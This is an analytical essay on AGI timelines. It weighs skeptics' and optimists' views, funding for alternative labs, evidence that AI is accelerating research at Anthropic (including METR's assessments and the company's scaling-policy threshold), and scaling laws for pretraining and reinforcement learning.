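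His company, Unreasonable Labs, has described an early test in which an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The system proposed a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing. When a Transformer reporter and her editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it proposed something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert. Scientists have been publishing papers on lattices inspired by butterfly wings for decades. The test is therefore not evidence that the symbolic part was necessary. It is also hard to say what would count as a truly new idea, since people also build inventions from things they already know.

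Tools make Marcus's position harder to separate from the optimists'. An agent that needs to double a forty-digit number can write and run a one-line program, which gives it exact symbolic computation without any change to the network. Marcus could call this the hybrid system he has been asking for, while the laboratories could call it present methods working as intended. They would still disagree about whether a model that can use symbolic tools also needs symbols in its own reasoning.

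### What the laboratories' spending implies

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues from what the laboratories buy, and his argument doesn't depend on any of these diagnoses. A supply chain of companies builds environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use before they start work. Patel therefore thinks the purchases make sense only if models won't soon learn as people do, which would mean that AGI is not close.

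He adds that a lab whose real aim was to automate AI research would not need to teach its model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. He infers that the labs expect their models to remain poor at generalizing and at learning on the job.

The usual reply is that a laboratory has to teach a common skill only once, and Patel accepts it for browsers and terminals. That explains why a laboratory would teach Excel in advance, but not why doing so takes so much work. If a model could learn as a person does, a laboratory could give one copy a few weeks of spreadsheet practice and release the result to everyone. Laboratories instead need specially built environments and many scored attempts, which is evidence that no such model exists yet.

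It is much weaker evidence about the next few years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory spends $2 million on spreadsheet environments and the improved model brings in an extra $1 million of profit a month. The environments pay for themselves in two months, so they are worth buying even if a human-like learner will make them obsolete in a year. A company would also buy them if it wasn't sure when such a learner would arrive, or if it needed to sell office software to pay for its research.

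So the spending is evidence against a human-like learner arriving within months. It is little evidence against Amodei's hunch of one to three years, because a laboratory that shared his hunch and one that expected no such learner until 2040 would both want to sell a model that can use Excel now. If Amodei is right that practice on a wide range of tasks makes models generalize, each new office program should cost much less to teach than the last. The cost of adding one more skill would therefore be better evidence than the total spending.

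Beren Millidge compares today's model training to the building of expert systems. In the 1970s, AI researchers asked doctors how they identified bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program could use only what the doctors could put into words. Developers now buy worked answers from specialists and train models to imitate them. Millidge thinks models that need so much expert effort must still lack the core of learning that an AGI would have.

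The comparison is only partly fair. A network can pick up patterns in the doctor's worked answers that the doctor never stated, and combine them with what it learned in pretraining, while a rule-based program could do neither. The two approaches are similar in the labor they require, since people still have to decide which skill comes next and pay experts to demonstrate it. Millidge says the comparison moved him only "slightly" toward expecting AGI later.

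### The money behind the alternatives

Five of these researchers, all but Marcus, have started companies that are trying to build what they think is missing.

| Company | Researcher | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever | Better generalization, by undisclosed methods | $7 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models based on JEPA | $1.03 billion |
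| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |
| Oak Lab | Rich Sutton, with Khurram Javed | Agents that never stop learning | Not counted |

SSI's total comes from Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), which reported in late August that the company might soon show its first product. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time Patel interviewed Sutskever. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July SSI took an investment from Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

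AMI Labs had about a dozen employees when it raised its $1.03 billion, Europe's largest seed round, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. That is roughly $86 million per employee. Two of the other companies are much smaller. Unreasonable Labs raised its $13.5 million in March, according to Transformer. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* calls Oak Lab a boutique firm. Oak Lab hopes to one day run an agent on 20 watts of power.

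The four known sums raised by the rivals come to a little over $9 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, or about $9 billion every four and a half days. The comparison is rough because the rivals raised their money over more than one year and will probably spend it over several, while the four companies' figure is for one year of recurring spending, not all of which is a bet on AGI.

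Comparing research budgets is more useful. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments in 2025. At that rate, the rivals together have enough money for about a year and a half of research at one large laboratory. Sutskever thinks researchers can show that a new idea works with less than that. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer convinced people because it kept working as others tried it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed.

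The funding is weak evidence of who is right. Nvidia has invested in both SSI and AMI Labs, and it will sell chips whichever approach wins. Large companies are pursuing these ideas too, with Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all doing their own work on world models.

### Forecasts that failed and claims that stand

Marcus has the longest public record of the skeptics, and some of his forecasts have held up poorly. The title of his March 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was wrong if taken at face value, because models improved enormously over the next four years. In the article itself, he argued more carefully that better word prediction was not the same as comprehension and that scaling laws "might not hold forever".

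In February 2025 Marcus wrote that AI companies' spending did not look sustainable, and told readers to "expect a major correction, possibly soon." Twenty months later, it hasn't come. He estimated that about half a trillion dollars had been invested by then, and four companies now plan to spend more than that in a single year, though not all of it on AI. He also expected customers to be disappointed when expensive reasoning models still made mistakes. Many probably have been, but demand has remained strong. It is too early to tell whether he was right that many AI companies will never earn back their investments.

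He has been right about other things. In the same article, he doubted Elon Musk's projection that AI would be smarter than any individual person by about the end of 2025, and that deadline passed without such a system. He also predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and many users complained when it came out.

The skeptics' narrowest claim, that scaling up pretraining would not be enough, has held up well, and the laboratories have in effect conceded it by adding reinforcement learning, tools and scaffolding. Marcus also claimed in 2025 that giving models more computing time to reason would probably not rescue the approach, though he allowed that it would help for a while with mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. His broader claim now looks doubtful, given how much coding agents have improved. People still dispute whether the gains extend to open-ended work, and even Amodei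 has doubts.

Sutskever is also still right on his central point, that people learn new skills from far less experience than models need in training. Amodei and Douglas acknowledge the gap but doubt that it will matter much. Sutton's complaint that models' weights normally stop changing after release is still true, but that alone doesn't show that models can't learn a job from notes and a long context.

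Patel admits that his expectations have changed. If someone had shown him Gemini 3, a Google model from late 2025, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He thinks it is reasonable to conclude that work requires more kinds of ability than he had realized. That conclusion is reasonable, but no evidence could prove a skeptic wrong if he names a new missing ability after every success, or an optimist if he blames every failure on another limitation that could be removed.

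Patel avoids this problem by making forecasts that could fail. He expects that by 2030 AI models will earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work, and that continual learning at a human level may take another 5 to 10 years. He also predicted that in 2026 the labs would probably release something they called continual learning, which would be real progress but well short of what people can do. Douglas expected continual learning to be more or less solved by the same deadline. A product with that name would fit both forecasts, so the way to tell which was right is to test whether the product can learn a job.

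## The case that automated research will find what is missing

The third view of the bet is that if some way of learning is missing, the models themselves can do much of the work of discovering it. Someone who holds this view can accept nearly everything Sutskever or Sutton says about today's models and still expect general intelligence within a few years. The models only need to be good at AI research, or to make human researchers much faster.

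Kokotajlo thinks automated research could compress many years of progress into a few. In some economic models, that progress takes months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI aims to have a model that can advance deep learning itself by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

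Clark's forecast could come true without any new discovery. Training a successor might just mean repeating the current process with more computing power and no people, and the new model would then lack whatever the old one lacked. For the third view to be right, automated research has to find methods that nobody has yet.

### Anthropic's plan to close the loop

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes how its work has changed. In 2021 people wrote the code on their laptops. Later they copied short snippets from chatbots, and now agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, which the company calls "closing the loop" and dates "20XX?", agents would be able to build and train models.

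Anthropic described this ambition to investors in its share prospectus of October 26, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. That is a much stronger claim than saying that AI helps with research, but it is about what Anthropic needs and doesn't show that closing the loop is possible.

In a version of its prospectus filed on November 2, Anthropic said it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive generations of leading models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that became technically possible. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the passage. The company is also considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.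 So the automated research that Anthropic says it can do safely still involves people, and their pace will partly determine how fast it goes.

### Can a system discover how to learn?

Patel finds the idea implausible. He argues that a system without a child's ability to learn is unlikely to discover how learning works, a problem human researchers have failed to solve for decades.

One reply is that a researcher can find out how an ability works without having it. Evolution produced human learning by blind trial and selection, but it took hundreds of millions of years, so the example shows only that the search is possible. A better reply is that faster experiments may be enough.

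Suppose an agent is looking for a way to update a model's weights after release without damaging what the model already knows. It could proceed like this:

1. Train a small model on one skill, such as translating French.
2. Teach it a second skill, such as writing database queries, with a candidate method for updating the weights.
3. Test both skills and record how much of the first one survived.
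4. Change the method and try again, thousands of times.

Present methods do best at this kind of work because a program can score every step. The agent can keep its results in a file, so its weights never have to change.

Choosing the test is the hard part. A method that protects two skills in a small model may fail in a large one that has to learn an office job over six months. Sutskever says the field does not understand why people generalize so much better than models, and if he is right, nobody yet knows what the test should measure. Patel's objection would be much weaker if researchers could build a small, quick test that predicted success at real jobs. Without one, agents could run a million experiments and find methods that greatly improve test scores but do not help models do those jobs.

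Patel's objection also applies most strongly to a system that works alone. People can choose the test, notice when the results look too good and decide which ideas to try in a large training run, while agents do the rest. The agents' value would then depend on how much time they save.

### A ten-year problem

Imagine that a missing method would take ten years to find at today's pace. Experiments that nobody can hurry take up 30% of that time, and automation makes everything else ten times faster. The problem then takes

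10 × (0.3 + 0.7/10) = 3.7 years.

Research as a whole has become 2.7 times faster, although most of the work has become ten times faster. The same arithmetic with other shares gives these results:

| Share of time that cannot be hurried | Years needed if the rest is 10 times faster | Years needed if the rest is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.1 |
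| 70% | 7.3 | 7.0 |

The share of time taken up by slow experiments matters much more than the speed of the agents. However fast everything else becomes, ten years can shrink to less than three only if those experiments take up less than 30% of the time, and to a few months only if they take up less than 10%. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore much easier to believe than the economic models that produce timelines of months.

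Which parts of research can't be hurried depends on the problem. A large training run takes weeks, and a thousand agents with good ideas may have to wait for the same chips. Learning on the job may be especially slow to study, because the obvious way to test whether an agent improves over six months at a company is to run it there for six months. A simulated company would be quicker, but researchers would have to trust the simulation. The 30% could change, though, because better researchers can skip experiments they would have learned little from, run others side by side, or use small models for questions that once needed large ones.

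The ten years are also a guess. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. If his range assumes research at today's pace, speeding up 70% of the work tenfold would shorten it to about 2 to 7.5 years.

### More code from Claude

Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its code Claude writes. In June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Infobae reports that Claude's share had passed 90% by September. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

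Research at Anthropic has not become 45 times faster. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate from the eightfold figure how much faster the company's researchers had become, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The discussion of his post shows why this is hard. If engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work as before, even instant coding could only double their output.

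By the same reasoning, an eightfold rise is possible only if other work used to take no more than an eighth of engineers' time, and a 45-fold rise only if it took about 2%. Few engineers worked that way. Much of the new code must therefore need less thought than the old code, or matter less. One suggestion in the discussion is that teams can now try more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

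Staff surveys are even less useful. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results gave little evidence about overall risk.

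### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied Anthropic's data on computing power, staffing and test results, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team then compared how quickly the company's models improved before and after October 2025.

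Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading of that figure, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

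The estimate depends a good deal on METR's method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different treatments of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other laboratories' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

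The estimate also depends on which models are included. METR had results for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more but found no sustained doubling. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's newer data brought the figure to 1.9. Because a few extra models can move the estimate that much, the difference between 1.7 and 2 is too small to rely on.

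Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a reasonable defence, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

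The formula for the ten-year problem can be used in reverse to estimate how much further the pace of progress could rise. This assumes, for simplicity, that AI caused all of the speed-up. If staff are 12 times as productive and progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI can't speed up just under half of the research, and the pace can never rise much above double the old one. If staff are only three times as productive, that share is about 29%, and the pace could eventually reach almost three and a half times the old one. For the same overall speed-up, a smaller gain in individual productivity therefore leaves more room for acceleration.

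METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it projects a single year's change of pace into a period when different parts of the research may become bottlenecks.

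### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for automated research, so the company has to decide whether its research has sped up. One of the two ways to reach the threshold is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that.

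The other is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which means two years of normal progress in one. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed progress up further. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, since chips and slow experiments also limit the pace.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July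 15.

The prospectus changed quickly after that. On November 2, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the definition. On November 10, it said it had done so, a day after saying that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an article that credits a bot as co-author, compares the successive filings and quotes the new wording. Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current models.

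The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it only expects. This is sensible for safety, since test results arrive after the research that produced them, and the company admits that it has failed to notice an acceleration until afterward. But a forecast is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. The announcement therefore adds little to METR's figures as evidence for the research claim.

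### Open-ended research

The index that METR used covers well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. A doubling on those tasks could bring continual learning no closer, because finding a new learning method also requires deciding what to try and what the results mean. There is much less evidence on that kind of work, and it is less encouraging.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, finds no intelligence explosion in OpenAI's data, and in September he read its results on real research tasks as flat. METR's reading concerns a different company, and the two could both be right if models speed up many small parts of research without getting much better at whole projects.

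That would also fit what people at Anthropic told METR, that research advances mainly with AI's help and much less through fully autonomous work. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR sees some signs that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

Models may already be better at criticizing research than at choosing it. Mowshowitz cites a comparison in which AI reviewers found more than 50% of the major errors in papers, while human reviewers found 27%. He warns that this doesn't show the AI reviewers' findings are more useful. Catching errors should still speed up the search for a new method, because researchers waste less time on false results.

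### Signs that the loop is working

Suppose an index of capability used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19. If researchers have simply acquired a very good tool, the index might keep rising 19 points a year. In a working loop, each new model would speed up work on the next by more than the last model did, so the index should rise by well over 19 points the following year, even without unusually fast growth in staff or computing power. METR has measured only one change of pace, which is consistent with either explanation.

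A company could find out how much of the gain comes from AI by having randomly chosen research teams use last year's model for three months while the rest use the newest. It would then compare how much each group's discoveries improved a standard training run. No competing laboratory will want to slow down half of its researchers, but outsiders would still learn more from a smaller trial than from a count of lines of code.

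The most direct evidence would be a discovery by agents. Suppose they proposed a new way of updating weights, a model that used it learned an unfamiliar job without losing its old skills, and another laboratory got the same result. The claim that automated research will find what is missing would then be right, even though present methods had not been enough by themselves. Whether agents or people had typed the code would matter much less.

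A slower pace would be harder to interpret. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that in September Amodei called on AI developers to slow down how fast they improve their models' capabilities. If they do, the index may stop accelerating even if automated research works. Forecasters will then need to know how much research the laboratories chose not to do.

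## Does more computing power still buy more capability?

The three views of the bet all depend partly on what more computing power can do. Optimists need it to keep producing better models, skeptics such as Sutskever expect the returns to dwindle, and automated researchers would need chips for their experiments. So far, more computing power still makes models better, but each equal gain takes several times as much as the last. Researchers can forecast the effect of doubling a training run fairly well, but nobody has shown that they can forecast the effect of a hundredfold increase, which matters more for the bet.

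### Prediction error in pretraining

Researchers track pretraining by how badly a model predicts the next token. Their measure, the loss, is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Some of this error can never go away, because no model can know which name a novelist will pick for a character. The rest is the reducible error, and in a well-designed series of models it falls as a power of the computing power that goes into training:

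L(C) = E + k/C^α

Here L is the error after training with computing power C, E is the part of the error that more computing power can't remove, k is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the rest, the reducible error, falls. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the computing power then cuts the reducible error by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power.

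An 11% cut in reducible error matters more than it seems to, because the error is an average per token and small reductions add up over a passage. If the reducible error starts at 0.5, on the natural-logarithm scale that researchers normally use, the cut lowers it by about 0.054 per token. Over 100 tokens the reductions total 5.4, so the better model assigns the whole passage a probability more than 200 times as high.

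OpenAI's models give a sense of what halving the reducible error might be worth. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before, which makes a millionfold increase in total. With an exponent of 0.05, all the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would correspond to halving the reducible error once.

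Nobody could have predicted GPT-4's abilities from that curve. The loss is an average over every token in the text, and only a tiny share of those tokens test a particular ability, such as working out a tax bill. The same drop in loss can come from a model getting better at tax bills or at predicting addresses and song lyrics.

Many abilities also need several correct steps in a row. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps and the model can't repair a mistake. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of the calculations correctly. At 90% it will finish 12%, and at 95% it will finish 36%. Someone who tests only whole calculations will see almost no success and then what looks like a sudden new ability, although the model was improving steadily.

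The curve also applies only to text like the training data. A model trained only on weather reports would keep getting better at predicting weather reports. This is a serious limit for the capabilities that skeptics say are missing, because few people write down how they learned a job over six months. Still, lower error has some practical value, since the Cursor models that predicted code better also did better in reinforcement learning.

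### Two curves for reinforcement learning

Developers have increased the computing power for reinforcement learning much faster than they learned to predict what it would do. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models and a similar leap between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. They set out to find a scaling law for this stage, and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.)

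They worked mainly with a model of 8 billion weights and a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training. Every 100 training steps, they had the model try each of those problems 16 times and recorded the share of correct answers, the pass rate. A pass rate can't go above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off:

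R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning so far, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point.
- R0 is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited training.
- Cmid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the main test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. They did the same with a larger model, fitting the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extending the curve to 45,000. Both forecasts closely matched the later scores. Developers can use such forecasts to drop poor recipes early. But 100,000 GPU-hours is only 1,000 chips running for a little over four days, and the test problems came from the same collection as the practice problems. The forecasts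 also worked best for stable recipes, and some of the recipes were unstable.

The more important finding for the bet is that the ceiling depends on the recipe. In these experiments, one piece of software generated the model's attempts and another updated its weights, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the formula for updating the weights or using a larger model also raised it by a large margin. Other popular tricks mostly changed how quickly a run reached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better with a small amount of computing power did worse with a large amount.

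A run that levels off therefore shows only that one combination of model, data and recipe is close to its limit, not that reinforcement learning in general is.

Other researchers use a simpler law with no ceiling at all. According to Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Meta reported that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps. The general form of this log-linear law is

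R(C) = R0 + b log(C/Cref)

where R0 now means the score at some reference amount of computing power, Cref, and b sets the slope. Every tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

The choice between these laws makes little difference at first and an enormous one later. Take an S-shaped curve with R0 = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1. At its midpoint the score is 0.40. Now draw a straight line through that point with the same slope:

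| Computing power, as a multiple of the midpoint | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.09 |

No model can solve 109% of the problems, so the straight line has to bend somewhere. At double the computing power, though, the two forecasts differ by less than a third of a percentage point, a gap that ordinary noise in the scores could easily hide.

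Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested both laws in October 2026. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model with reinforcement learning in two separate runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics with some coding. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, by which point the run had used nearly twice as much computing power as at step 200.

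Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts were reliable to the end of the test for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning, and scores on single benchmarks fluctuated more than the average of several. Two runs of one model are too few to settle which law is better in general, but they show that a near-perfect early fit is almost no evidence of which law will hold later.

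The researchers also offer a mathematical explanation for the shape, in which reinforcement learning makes a model choose workable strategies more often. A model that picks a workable strategy 30% of the time has a lot to gain, while one that already does so 95% of the time has very little. Both laws approximate a short stretch of that process well. If this explanation is right, a developer whose run has leveled off needs harder problems or a better model to make further gains, and more hours on the same problems won't help much.

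### Longer training or longer thinking

In a November 2025 paper, Ord makes the best-known case that reinforcement learning is a poor use of computing power. He compares it with letting a finished model think for longer. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. (A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.) Both charts show scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest, over a roughly hundredfold range of computing power. One chart varies the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies the computing power used to answer the questions.

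His estimate goes like this:

1. A hundred times the computing power for answering took the model from roughly 20% to 80%.
2. A hundred times the computing power for reinforcement learning took it from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep.
3. At half the slope, a climb from 20% to 80% needs twice as many factors of ten, so it takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.
4. Two earlier studies suggest that a hundredfold increase in training, the size of one step between GPT models, is worth about a thousandfold increase at the time of use.
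5. Twice as many factors of ten again makes a million. One GPT-sized step would therefore take a million times the reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's later charts are broadly consistent with the third step. In a chart for o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88% as the amount of reinforcement learning increases 10,000-fold. O3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. Ord finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5. That would fit his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but he infers that figure and has no independent source for it.

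Ord argues that reasoning models improved quickly despite such poor returns because developers had used almost no reinforcement learning before. DeepSeek, for example, used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computing power for its pretraining. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, doing ten times as much raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times that cost, an increase of only about 9%.

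Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute only while it uses much less compute than pre-training. A chart from xAI suggested that the two stages were using equal amounts by Grok 4, in July 2025. From there, ten times as much reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. For a million times as much, Ord calculates that xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips it used for Grok 4 with five new data centers the size of the original one, and then use five years of the world's electricity.

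He also argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with the ordinary model it probably came from. At the same answer length, the reasoning model did somewhat better. It did far better when it used its ability to think productively for about 30 times as long. A developer pays for training once, but the extra thinking adds a cost every time a customer asks a hard question.

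Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5. After that, he thought the industry might be "losing the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence."

### How far to trust the estimate

The figure of a million is fragile because it comes from the slopes of a few lines on a chart. Taken literally, the scores in the first two steps imply that tenfold more thinking adds 30 points and tenfold more reinforcement learning adds 16.5. A 60-point gain would then need about 3.6 factors of ten, or about 4,300 times as much reinforcement learning, which is less than half of Ord's rounded 10,000. Any error in the slope grows further when he extends the comparison to a GPT-sized step, and one of the two studies behind that extension is about board games.

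Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises a more serious version of this problem, which is that a better recipe can change the slope itself. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If today's laboratories have doubled the slope since o1, the 10,000 in the third step becomes 100 and the million becomes 1,000. The experiments used far less computing power than o1 and o3, so the doubling may not hold at that larger scale. But OpenAI had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the cost, and it would be surprising if recipes hadn't improved since.

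Ord connects the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the next token corrects the model at every position. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and receive one score, and he estimates that it gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from the same computing power. This probably explains why reinforcement learning needs so much computing power, but not why the slope is shallow, because a fixed inefficiency would shift the whole line to the right on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

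Growing answer length could explain some of the slope. Suppose a model's answers get steadily longer during training, so that step 1,000 takes ten times as much computing power as step 100. The total computing power then grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much allows only ten times as many steps. Developers can limit this effect, for instance by cutting off attempts that run too long, as Khatri and colleagues do.

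The credit is also hard to divide between training and thinking. The ordinary Claude model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so neither the reinforcement learning nor the longer answers would have produced the full gain alone. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that earlier ones couldn't do with any amount of thinking. For those tasks, the gain from training can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

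Epoch AI nonetheless accepts much of Ord's argument. When a model can solve a problem by thinking longer, that is often the more efficient choice, and harder tasks often need more steps. Ord therefore seems right that the phase when reinforcement learning needed little computing power had to end, and that much of its benefit requires extra computing power every time the model is used. But his figure of a million is much too uncertain to support a forecast of when progress will slow.

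### The frontier since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no sign of a slowdown by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI compiles the index by combining test results for models from all the main developers, using models that took several of the tests to estimate how hard each test is. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Globaia, a site that charts the data, explains that these numbers are arbitrary, so a score is informative only in comparison with another model's. Earlier scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results.

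In its early September 2026 edition, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The trend for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI divided the data by date instead and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward.

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
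|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

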